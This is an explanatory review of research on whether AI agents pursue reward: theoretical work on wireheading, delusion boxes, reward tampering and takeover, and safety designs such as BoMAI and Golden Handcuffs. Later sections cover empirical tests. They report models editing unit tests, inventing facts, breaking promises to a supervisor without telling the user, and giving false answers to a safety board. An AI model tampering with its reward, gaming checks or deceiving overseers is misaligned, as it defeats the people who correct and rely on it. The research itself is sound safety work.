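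Mao and colleagues compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining, and the later one from shortly after training began on higher-quality, more task-focused data. Both learned from the same recorded responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With responses from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. Since the responses and rewards were identical for both checkpoints, the quality of the responses and rewards cannot explain why one gained more than the other. The test problems were synthetic, so contamination is unlikely to explain all of the gains.

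Most of the average gain of 4.5 points came from one of the 16 runs, which went from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent accuracy. The other 15 gained less than half a point on average. Random updates occasionally produce a good model, but picking out the best run requires knowing the correct answers. In another experiment, random tokens replaced the questions. The best run reached 68.5 per cent when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent without it. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't reliably use.

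These models cannot have improved by learning what the grader rewards, because its rewards did not favour any particular behaviour. Better performance after reinforcement learning therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned to pursue reward, or even that it has learned anything from the reward.

### When a KL penalty fails to hold

The calculation with β = 0.05 suggests that a KL penalty can keep a policy close to behaviour that people trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this protection weakens when the reference policy is a learned imitation of the trusted one. Suppose the imitator presses the button with a probability of one in a million per episode, but the people it learned from never press it. A robot that presses the button once in a million episodes then matches the imitator perfectly, but its KL divergence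 from the people is infinite.

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that weighs programs by their length, as AIXI does. Suppose one program describes people who only collect trash, and a second adds the clause "once the lamp turns purple, press the button forever". If the clause takes 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the weight of the first. The two programs make identical predictions until the lamp turns purple, so more data from people who collect trash cannot change this ratio. When the lamp turns purple, the imitator assigns a press a probability of about one in a million. After one press, only the second of the two programs fits the data, and the imitator predicts that the presses will continue.

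A policy that begins to press at that moment incurs the penalty once, about 13.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). At β = 0.05, this reduces the reward by 0.69, while each press adds 0.5 more than collecting trash. The optimal policy still presses about 2 per cent of the time if the episode lasts only one step after the lamp turns purple, and 99.8 per cent of the time if it lasts two.

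Cohen and colleagues prove that after any event that has never happened before, some policy gets close to the highest achievable value with a limited total KL divergence from the imitator. This divergence depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the goal and the target value. It does not depend on how long the agent goes on acting or, directly, on how much training data the imitator has seen. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but the complexity of the simplest one left grows extremely slowly. Total variation, another common measure of the distance between policies, would be worse, because it would let only the reward-maximising actions become more likely, even with a perfect imitation as the reference.

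They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and PPO trained a policy based on another copy to play the teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Instead of a penalty weight, the teacher had a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, since the base model gave continued silence a fairly high probability once it had started. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time. In longer conversations, silence was at least as frequent, although the average KL divergence per token was lower. Another language model compared conversations and preferred the untrained teacher to the one trained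 with the 20-nat budget 89 per cent of the time.

Ten nats correspond to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that many real conversations in the training data have a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the trained teacher was probably further from the people who wrote the data than from the model that imitates them. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch to simple behaviour that no demonstrator showed while diverging little from the model that imitates the demonstrators. It doesn't show that a language model would switch to seeking maximal reward, because silence was simple for other reasons. The evidence also comes from only six trained agents. The team discarded a seventh because it had learned too little.

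The theorem proves that a high-reward policy exists within the KL budget, but not that training would find it. The result is more worrying for agents that plan, because a policy-gradient learner would still have to sample the first press.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that is still reasonably probable. If one of these hypotheses describes the real demonstrators and they would never press, the imitator gives pressing a probability of zero, and any policy that presses has an infinite penalty. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall. Nobody has found a practical way to compute this imitator, and Cohen and colleagues concede that keeping an agent so close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses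 people.

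## Why AIXI would interfere with its reward, and whether trained agents would

Pressing the button instead of collecting trash is a simple case of *wireheading*, in which an agent takes control of its reward instead of doing the task. The warning that advanced agents would do this comes largely from the study of AIXI. *Delusion Box*, a short reference article, credits an early version of the warning to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, which would prevent its users from training it as intended.

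### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a device, the *delusion box*, that sits between the environment and the agent's inputs. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program for the device to run. The program can replace whatever the environment sends with anything else. In the robot's room, the delusion box could supply any camera image and any reward the robot chose.

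Ring and Orseau consider four agents that all plan as AIXI does but maximise different things. The first is a reinforcement learning agent, of which AIXI is a special case, and it sets its reward to 1. Suppose it gives probability P to the box's existence and expects an average reward of r̄ if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau make the comparison as unfavourable to the box as they can. Trying to use a box that doesn't exist earns nothing, and not trying in a world without one earns the maximum. Even so, the agent uses the box once

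$$P>P\,\bar r+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is, once}\quad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For a robot that earns 0.5 by collecting trash, this threshold is 2/3. This is an upper limit, since the agent would act at a lower credence if the payoffs were less extreme. For example, the robot tests a harmless button at any credence above 1/11.

The goal-seeking agent has a fixed goal and no reward signal, but it judges success by its observations. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If the robot can show itself a tidy room in one step and needs five steps to tidy the real one, it uses the box once P exceeds 1/16. The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its inputs, so it makes the box produce perfectly predictable ones.

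Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it learns nothing about the world from inputs it has written itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But because it is indifferent to rewards, nobody could use them to make it collect trash.

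They call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. They also assume the agent has already explored enough to believe in the box. AIXI may stop exploring before then and overlook the box, just as it never tries the button when its credence is 1/33.

In the second half of the paper, the environment can also read and overwrite the agent's program. An agent that has set its reward to 1 can then lose reward only if something changes its program. Ring and Orseau conclude that, under certain conditions, the optimal reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive. Their argument covers a special case in which the program can change only into a "simpleton" that always earns 0. The reinforcement learning agent can use the box to falsify only its reward and keep watching the world for threats, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking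 agents have to blind themselves to use it.

### What does the reward measure?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) examines what an agent would conclude about its reward from experience. It imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The box is always right, so the example sets aside the problem of measuring the wrong thing.

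Two hypotheses could explain the agent's past rewards. The first is that reward equals the number on the box, and therefore measures the state of the world. The second is that reward equals the number that reaches the camera. Both predict the same rewards as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, so more experience of this kind cannot show which is correct.

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, describes how an agent could test whether its reward is the number on a display or the number a camera sees. The agent puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, as it must, because the reward really is whatever the camera sees. This refutes the first hypothesis, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

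Suppose the magic box shows 0.5 while the robot works, and the paper has a 1 on it. If AIXI loses a whole step's reward by holding up the paper under the first hypothesis, the possible gain and loss are the same as for a trial press of the button. At γ = 0.9, AIXI then runs the test if its credence in the second hypothesis exceeds 1/11. If it loses only a tenth of a step's reward, the threshold falls to 1/101.

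Replacing the magic box with another measure does not help because, as Cohen explains in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, some physical system always has to deliver the number. He also says that designers can't just tell the agent to improve the world, because there is no clear way to turn a sentence into a rule for choosing actions. Language models now act on written instructions, but they learn to do so in training, partly from rewards, so it is still unclear what they have learned to pursue.

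The last step of the argument is that intervention leads to conflict with people. The agent can always use more energy to slightly raise the probability that the camera will see a 1 forever, for example by protecting the camera from asteroids or from people who might interfere. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would leave people no energy to live on.

Interfering with the reward is worthwhile only if the agent's horizon is long enough. Suppose that gaining lasting control of the reward requires n steps without reward and then gives a reward of 1 per step forever, while working honestly gives 0.5 per step forever. Gaining control is better when γⁿ exceeds 0.5, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, it is better only if it takes at most six steps, but at γ = 0.999 it can take up to 692.

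### Which assumptions hold for which agent

The conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the agent plans to maximise reward. AIXI satisfies some of them by construction, but whether others hold depends on its prior or the world.

| Assumption | AIXI | Trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent plans to get as much reward as possible | Holds by construction | Someone must show it; a policy gradient does not require the network to predict reward |
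| It considers both hypotheses about its reward | Holds by construction if both are computable | Someone must show it |
| It runs tests that are worth their cost | Holds by construction, given its beliefs | Someone must show it; training on many tasks encourages it on similar tasks |
| It has no strong initial bias towards the first hypothesis | Depends on the universal computer | Depends on the architecture and the training data |
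| The test is cheap | Depends on the environment | Depends on the environment |
| The agent's actions can give it lasting control of its reward | Depends on the environment | Depends on the environment and the agent's access |
| It would win a contest with people over resources | Depends on what it has learned | Someone must show it |

A strong enough initial bias would stop even AIXI from running the test. If the second hypothesis takes ten more bits to describe than the first, AIXI gives it a credence of about 1/1,025 and leaves the paper alone at both of the thresholds above. But the bias protects people only by keeping AIXI from finding out which hypothesis is true. If a sheet of paper with a number on it ever fell in front of the camera by accident, AIXI would get the result without running the test.

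For trained networks, the first assumption matters most. Turner disputes this assumption, and the magic box argument doesn't rebut his objection, because Cohen and colleagues start with an agent that already plans towards a goal it learns from its observations. A robot with only the rule "if there is trash in view, pick it up" has no hypotheses about reward to test. But if training does produce a network that plans for reward, the rest of the argument applies to it to the extent that the other assumptions hold.

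### Objections to the argument

Developers usually train agents in episodes, and rewards from later episodes do not count towards the current one. An agent that maximises the reward of a single episode gains nothing from a fortress it would finish only after the episode ends. This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme version of the conclusion, but it does not prevent tampering that raises reward within the episode. Pressing the button takes one step, the reward hacking that developers have observed also happens within episodes, and a long task gives the agent more time to tamper.

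Episodic training also does not determine what a network aims at. It selects against concern for later episodes only when that concern reduces reward in the current one.

A second objection is that an agent with other aims has a reason to avoid the button. Suppose the robot cares only about a tidy room and understands that each rewarded press makes further presses more likely. Pressing would gradually turn it into a robot that neglects the trash, which is bad by its present standards. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose a similar principle for building agents, called *current-RF optimisation*. The agent judges every plan by its present reward function, including plans that would change that function, so it has no incentive to change that function.

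This objection doesn't apply to AIXI, because no reward can change what AIXI maximises. For a trained network, it holds only if the network acquires the other aim, and enough understanding of its own training, before it finds the button. The Q-learning robot changed its preference after seven accidental presses without understanding anything. An agent that protects its current aims also protects them from its developers, who may have good reasons to correct those aims.

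Keeping the reward function fixed does not protect its inputs either. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent never changes its goal but still shows itself a picture of a tidy room. One remedy is to define the goal on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls this the natural way to avoid wireheading. It requires an accurate model, but according to the same page, an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, since it may mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself.

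A third objection is that AIXI is the wrong comparison because developers use reward to communicate what they want. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) gives conditions under which maximising a reward can express a goal, and treats the agent's desires and the designer's as separate cases. A reward can therefore express what the designer wants without being what the agent wants. The problem then resembles an *assistance game*, in which a machine tries to serve a person's goal without knowing exactly what that goal is.

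In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent treats the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer wanted, assuming that the function seemed suitable for the situations the designer had in mind. If the designer imagined only rooms without buttons, a reward function that favours pressing buttons is weak evidence that the designer wants them pressed, so a cautious agent would leave them alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this risk-averse planning can reduce the side effects of badly specified rewards.

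A robot in an assistance game also gains nothing from forging its reward. Suppose the operator sends a 1 with probability 0.9 if the room is tidy and 0.1 if it isn't. A 1 from the operator multiplies the odds that the room is tidy by 9. A 1 that the robot produced itself would have appeared whether or not the room was tidy, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

But the argument about the magic box starts from the same idea that people send a reward to show that they are satisfied with something. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied people, and that no observation can refute this. The robot in the assistance game avoids the mistake only because its designers built in the assumption that a reward is information about the room. This assumption is a strong initial bias towards the first hypothesis. The bias is desirable here, but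 nobody has shown that ordinary training produces it.

The commenter on AIXI Labs' announcement made a practical version of the same objection, that developers would stop using a reward signal that no longer worked. This is a strong point as long as the developers notice the problem and can still turn the system off. The final assumption in the table concerns agents that could prevent them from doing so.

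### An agent outside its world

In AIXI's formula, the camera, the wire and the magic box are part of the environment, where AIXI can interfere with them, but the formula leaves out AIXI's own computation. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. They compare it with a video game player, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but is not part of the game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts such a player, Alexei, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in.

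AIXI could therefore learn to guard its camera without correctly predicting what would happen if someone rewrote its program. It can consider an environment in which all reward stops after some event, but not one in which the event changes how it chooses. Ring and Orseau's survival argument requires that the agent's choices can be changed in this way, so they had to put its program into the environment.

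The most direct repair is to treat actions and observations alike, as parts of one sequence that a single program might print. Wyeth and Hutter analyse this variant under the name *joint AIXI*. It differs from AIXI in what it infers from its own behaviour. Suppose one hypothesis, with probability 0.8, describes a room without a wire and a robot that presses 10 per cent of the time. The other, with probability 0.2, describes a room with a wire and a robot that presses half the time. When joint AIXI considers a press, it counts the press as evidence and raises the probability of the wire to

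$$\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.1}\approx0.56$$

AIXI would leave it at 0.2. Wyeth and Hutter say joint AIXI follows a form of *evidential decision theory*, in which an agent treats its own choices as evidence about the world.

They prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn a trivial environment where the reward repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some infinite sequences of actions, its predictions never settle on this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole record of rewards falls to zero. By contrast, AIXI's mixture always gives that record at least the weight of the short program that copies actions into rewards.

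Rescaling joint AIXI's predictions at each step so that they add up to 1 partly fixes this failure. Solomonoff's weights do not add up to proper probabilities, because some programs stop producing output. With the rescaling, joint AIXI learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter think this result probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

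These theorems are about joint AIXI and do not show that AIXI itself fails. The negative theorem also lets an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI's own policy might never produce that sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments. They favour *reflective AIXI*, which uses the reflective oracle that Kim and Lee also rely on. The oracle lets the agent include itself among its hypotheses, and some reflective oracles are limit computable. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so its implications for an agent that improves itself are unclear.

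### Utilities other than reward

Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) replaces the reward in AIXI's formula with a utility that the agent assigns to each possible history of actions and observations. Some hypotheses, however, predict only the beginning of a history. If a hypothesis gives all possible next observations a combined probability of 0.9, the agent has to decide how to interpret the missing 0.1.

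One interpretation is that the agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying, so the designer has to assign a utility to a history that ends there. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing 0.1 as complete ignorance about what comes next. They calculate expected utility with a *Choquet integral*, a tool from imprecise probability theory that here assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation. If utility is the sum of rewards and no reward is negative, the worst continuation brings no further reward, so AIXI's usual value function is a special case. Some utilities that make sense under the death interpretation do not fit this scheme.

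This work defines what a more general AIXI would maximise, but it does not guarantee safety. A designer could now penalise any history in which the robot presses the button, but would still have to define tidiness in terms of what the robot sees and does, and a robot with a delusion box can falsify what it sees. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* instead considers an agent that never perceives its reward directly but can estimate it with an experiment, which may have drawbacks. The article derives a regret bound for this setting.

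### A myopic agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, keep the reward but limit what the agent can gain from outside events. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards. BoMAI maximises only the current episode's reward. The episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. Power in the outside world would therefore come too late to affect the reward BoMAI maximises.

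Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this reasoning. The computer stores the reward in memory after the operator enters it. BoMAI might model its reward as the stored number, and predict that it could persuade the operator to start something outside that would later change the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, treating the stored number as the reward fits all past data. This is the same problem as with the camera and the magic box, and the episode boundary doesn't solve it.

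They respond by changing the prior. Each of BoMAI's hypotheses is a program with limited memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Each additional cell of episode memory multiplies the hypothesis's weight by a number β below 1. A program that tracks outside events during the episode should need more cells than one that tracks only the room. With β = 0.5, twenty more cells reduce its weight by a factor of about a million.

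BoMAI has a performance guarantee and a safety guarantee. Both assume that its hypotheses include the true environment and the policy of a human mentor who sometimes takes over. BoMAI then eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over to the mentor goes to zero. The safety guarantee also assumes that, among sufficiently accurate hypotheses, those that link reward to outside effects of BoMAI's actions need more episode memory than the true one does. Under these assumptions, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless hypotheses approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

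The assumption about memory is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Cohen and colleagues cite published results in which successful learning programs used more memory in larger environments, and they call this a proof of concept. A smaller β also lowers the weight of the true hypothesis, which can slow learning. The theorem holds only from some unknown episode onward, so it gives no protection before then. BoMAI also needs far too much computation to run.

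Even a BoMAI with no goals outside the room has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could deal with this by trial and error. Trial and error seems reasonable for a wrong proof, but less so for an answer that someone acts on outside the room before finding the mistake.

### Golden Handcuffs

BoMAI restricts the agent's surroundings and its horizon. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) introduces an agent that can act in any environment but is pessimistic about novelty. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −L, for some large L. After long experience of good rewards, a new scheme can improve on them only slightly and, by the agent's beliefs, could lead to a very large loss.

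If the agent gives probability q to a reward of −L forever, its expected return is at most

$$1-(L+1)\,q$$

Whenever the best policy's expected return is −1 or lower, the agent lets a trusted mentor take the next step. With L = 999, a 1 in 500 probability of a return of −L is enough to trigger this. Suppose the robot has collected trash for years and the button is new. A program that reproduces the past but gives −999 forever after the first press might take only eight more bits than the program for a harmless room. Its weight is then about 1/256 of the other program's, which is high enough to make pressing look bad. As long as collecting trash still looks safe, the robot keeps doing it without calling the mentor.

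The agent also hands control to its mentors at random times so that it can learn from them. At step t, it starts such a period with probability $t^{-1/3}$. After a million steps, with γ = 0.9, it starts one about once in every 100 steps outside these periods and gives the mentor control for 23 steps, so the mentor still acts nearly a fifth of the time. After a billion steps, the mentor's share is about 3 per cent.

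Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step, provided that its hypotheses include the true environment and the real rewards are never negative. Their safety theorem also assumes a universal prior like AIXI's. It applies to any event that a program of K bits can recognise from the history, such as the first press of a button or the first piece of paper in front of the camera. If L is at least $2^{K+C}$, where C is an unknown constant, the reward-maximising part of the agent never causes the event before a mentor has done so. This covers catastrophes that the mentors would never cause, if a short enough program can recognise them.

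Each additional bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the L that the guarantee requires, and a larger L weakens the performance guarantee. If L is $2^{20}$, γ is 0.9 and the true environment has a 100-bit program, one term alone in the bound on the sum of squared shortfalls is about 6 × 10²³. No squared shortfall can exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out until the agent has taken at least that many steps. The agent may learn much faster, but Ebtekar and Cohen have not yet tested it in experiments.

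The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may never achieve something that is simple to describe but that its mentors cannot do. Like AIXI, it is incomputable, though Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks may approximate Solomonoff's theory well enough for a practical version. They also note that their theorems do not rule out the agent building a successor without the handcuffs. By the time a mentor takes over the original agent, it may be too late to stop the successor.

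## Tests of whether trained models pursue reward

A robot that wants a tidy room and a robot that wants reward both collect trash when the button has no wire, so their behaviour in that case doesn't show which is which. The same problem arises with a language model whenever its grader rewards what the developers want. A useful test needs a case where the task and the reward favour different choices and the model knows that they do.

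Other kinds of machine learning have this problem too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which in the standard levels is always at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a similar test, an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

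An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done better only because it avoided lava and monsters. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which their agents would have hit an invisible coin. The agents hit the visible coin more often than that, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

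These agents learned to pursue a correlate of reward, as one would expect from Turner's argument about selection. An agent that aimed at reward and knew where it came from would have collected the coin. But small game-playing networks aren't trained on text about rewards or graders, so CoinRun is weak evidence about what a language model would learn.

More varied training largely solves the problem in CoinRun. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level. This works because running to the end no longer earns full reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that it may fail for a model that pursues reward itself. Such a model gets full reward in every training environment where it correctly predicts what the grader will reward, however varied the environments are, so training does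 not penalise it.

### Reward hacking without beliefs about a grader

*Reward hacking* means getting reward through a flaw in the grader without doing the task as its designers intended. *Reward-seeking* is the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Turner's definition of a reward optimiser is stricter, requiring that a model reliably choose reward when it can either do the task or get reward, but not both.

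A model can hack its reward without seeking it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to score points by circling and crashing into targets, and never finished the race. It didn't need any concept of a grader to do this. A model that writes good code only because it expects the grader to reward good code is seeking reward, even though it isn't reward hacking.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking in language models with one to two billion parameters. They trained each model against a learned reward model and used two stronger reward models as a stand-in for true quality. By the end of training, 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality.

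The models learned different behaviour depending on the reward model used in training. Neither reward model checked facts, but one gave higher scores for confident details and the other for displays of diligence. Wang and colleagues asked the trained models about some 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. Models trained for confident details invented an answer in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. Those trained for diligence did so in 17 and 30 per cent, depending on the base model, but left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. The models were no more likely than before training to agree with a user's wrong suggestion, because neither reward model gave higher scores for doing so.

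Wang and colleagues also compared 228 pairs of responses of nearly equal quality but very different reward. None of the responses contained text addressed to the grader. A model could seek reward without writing such text, and the team did not test what the models believed about their graders. But such beliefs are not needed to explain the results, because a policy gradient can fit a model to its grader's mistakes even if the model has no concept of the grader.

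### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI published a test in July 2026. It changes what a model believes about its grader and measures how far the model's behaviour changes to match.

The simplest way to tell a model what the grader prefers would be to state it in the prompt. But a capable model might not believe the statement, or might recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want. In one example, GPT-5.5 concluded that the contrast between the grader's and the user's preferences was a test, and wrote its code in the user's preferred style.

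The team therefore finetuned the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, about a world in which the belief was true. The documents describe what the grader rewards but include no examples of an AI model acting on it, because the model could have imitated them.

Changing only a model's beliefs about the grader gave ambiguous results. Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. A model that learns that its grader prefers comprehensions may start writing them to please the grader, or because it infers that users like them too. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and switched to comprehensions.

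To remove this ambiguity, Højmark and colleagues put two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer prefers loops, and another copy learns the reverse. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half of them about each authority. If f stands for comprehensions, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

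where R is the share of responses that use comprehensions. The first term comes from the copy whose grader G prefers them and whose developer D doesn't, and the second from the other copy. A model that always follows the grader scores 1, and one that always follows the developer scores −1. A model that writes loops out of habit scores 0, even if past rewards created the habit.

Rates close to 0 or 1 can't move much closer to those limits, so for most comparisons the team replaced each rate with its log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)). They tested three style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or stopping at them. The alternatives to the grader were language model users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law.

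Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each trained to please a different authority. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority every time. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. They attribute this mainly to weak training, since the original model favoured the grader even more. This is plausible, but it means that a change in the measure is more trustworthy than its absolute value.

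### Broken promises

OpenAI provided four checkpoints of its reasoning model o3, all from reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Højmark and colleagues finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of authorities, every style and both directions.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, late checkpoints sided with the grader more than early ones did, whichever authority opposed it. Their choices between two other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to authorities in general. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a test that involves a promise, but smaller and less certain on tasks with ethical dilemmas and on longer programming exercises.

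The team then replaced the neutral styles with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In their promise test, the model can finish a coding task only with a tool that requires administrator rights. It can get those rights only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

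| Checkpoint of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

Before finetuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate, so documents about a grader that rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it mostly honest. One explanation is that it had expected its grader to reward completion all along. Both sets of documents reduced the early checkpoint's promise-breaking to well below its previous level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest, so the difference between two copies is more informative than either rate alone.

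In a second test, where the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, the difference between the copies was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

The model's reasoning before it answers sometimes makes the choice explicit. In one run, a late copy recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It worked out that the grader's unit tests would fail if it stayed honest. It then made the promise and broke it without telling the user. The team picked this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

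These results are good evidence that the late checkpoint sought reward on these tasks, but they don't show that it was a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Breaking the promise is dishonest, but it lets the model finish the coding task as well as satisfy the grader. In the tests of coding style, the model sacrifices nothing to get reward. A test of Turner's definition would have to offer reward for leaving the task undone.

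### From reward hacking to reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to hack their rewards. One was based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5. Both had learned, through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, to edit the unit tests meant to check their work.

On short Python tasks where models could use either comprehensions or loops, training raised the average shift towards the style the grader favoured from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The finetuning documents never mentioned the exploits that the models had learned. The training probably taught something more general than those exploits, because a model that had learned only to edit test files would have had no reason to change how it built lists to suit the grader.

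The comparison was with the original models, though, not with models given the same amount of reinforcement learning on tests they couldn't cheat, so it doesn't separate the effect of reward hacking from that of reinforcement learning itself. The smaller rise in Kimi K2.5 is also hard to interpret, because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which a model from another company may not regard as its own.

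The study has several other limitations. The trend over training comes from a single run of one model. Most tasks were short, and the copies didn't always recall what they had learned from the documents, especially in more complex tasks, so a small difference doesn't necessarily mean a model is indifferent to its grader. Finetuning may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Each figure comes from one finetuned copy per condition, but when the team repeated one condition five times, the final rates differed by only 4 points. That check used a smaller model, an earlier recipe and heavily overlapping sets of documents, so it probably understates the variation. Even so, the variation would have to be many times larger to explain a 78-point difference.

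### What models write about their graders

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked at the same part of o3's training in a March 2026 post for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the story the task presents. For example, a model fixing a bug might reason about which hidden tests will run on its code.

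Metagaming became more common during training, in tests of both alignment and capability. In one alignment test, it increased even though the total length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same. The model also began to search its environment for a grader. In the alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although it hadn't trained on alignment tasks.

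Reasoning about a grader does not always change what a model does. In one alignment test, the model is asked to fill in a survey about its wish for power and then give a copy to a safety board. As training went on, the model considered more possibilities for what the test rewarded, but it gave the board false answers about as often at the end as at the beginning. Successful reward hacking in the training environments also remained very rare throughout, even though the promise test showed a large increase in reward-seeking over the same period. A low rate of reward hacking is therefore poor evidence that a model is not seeking reward.

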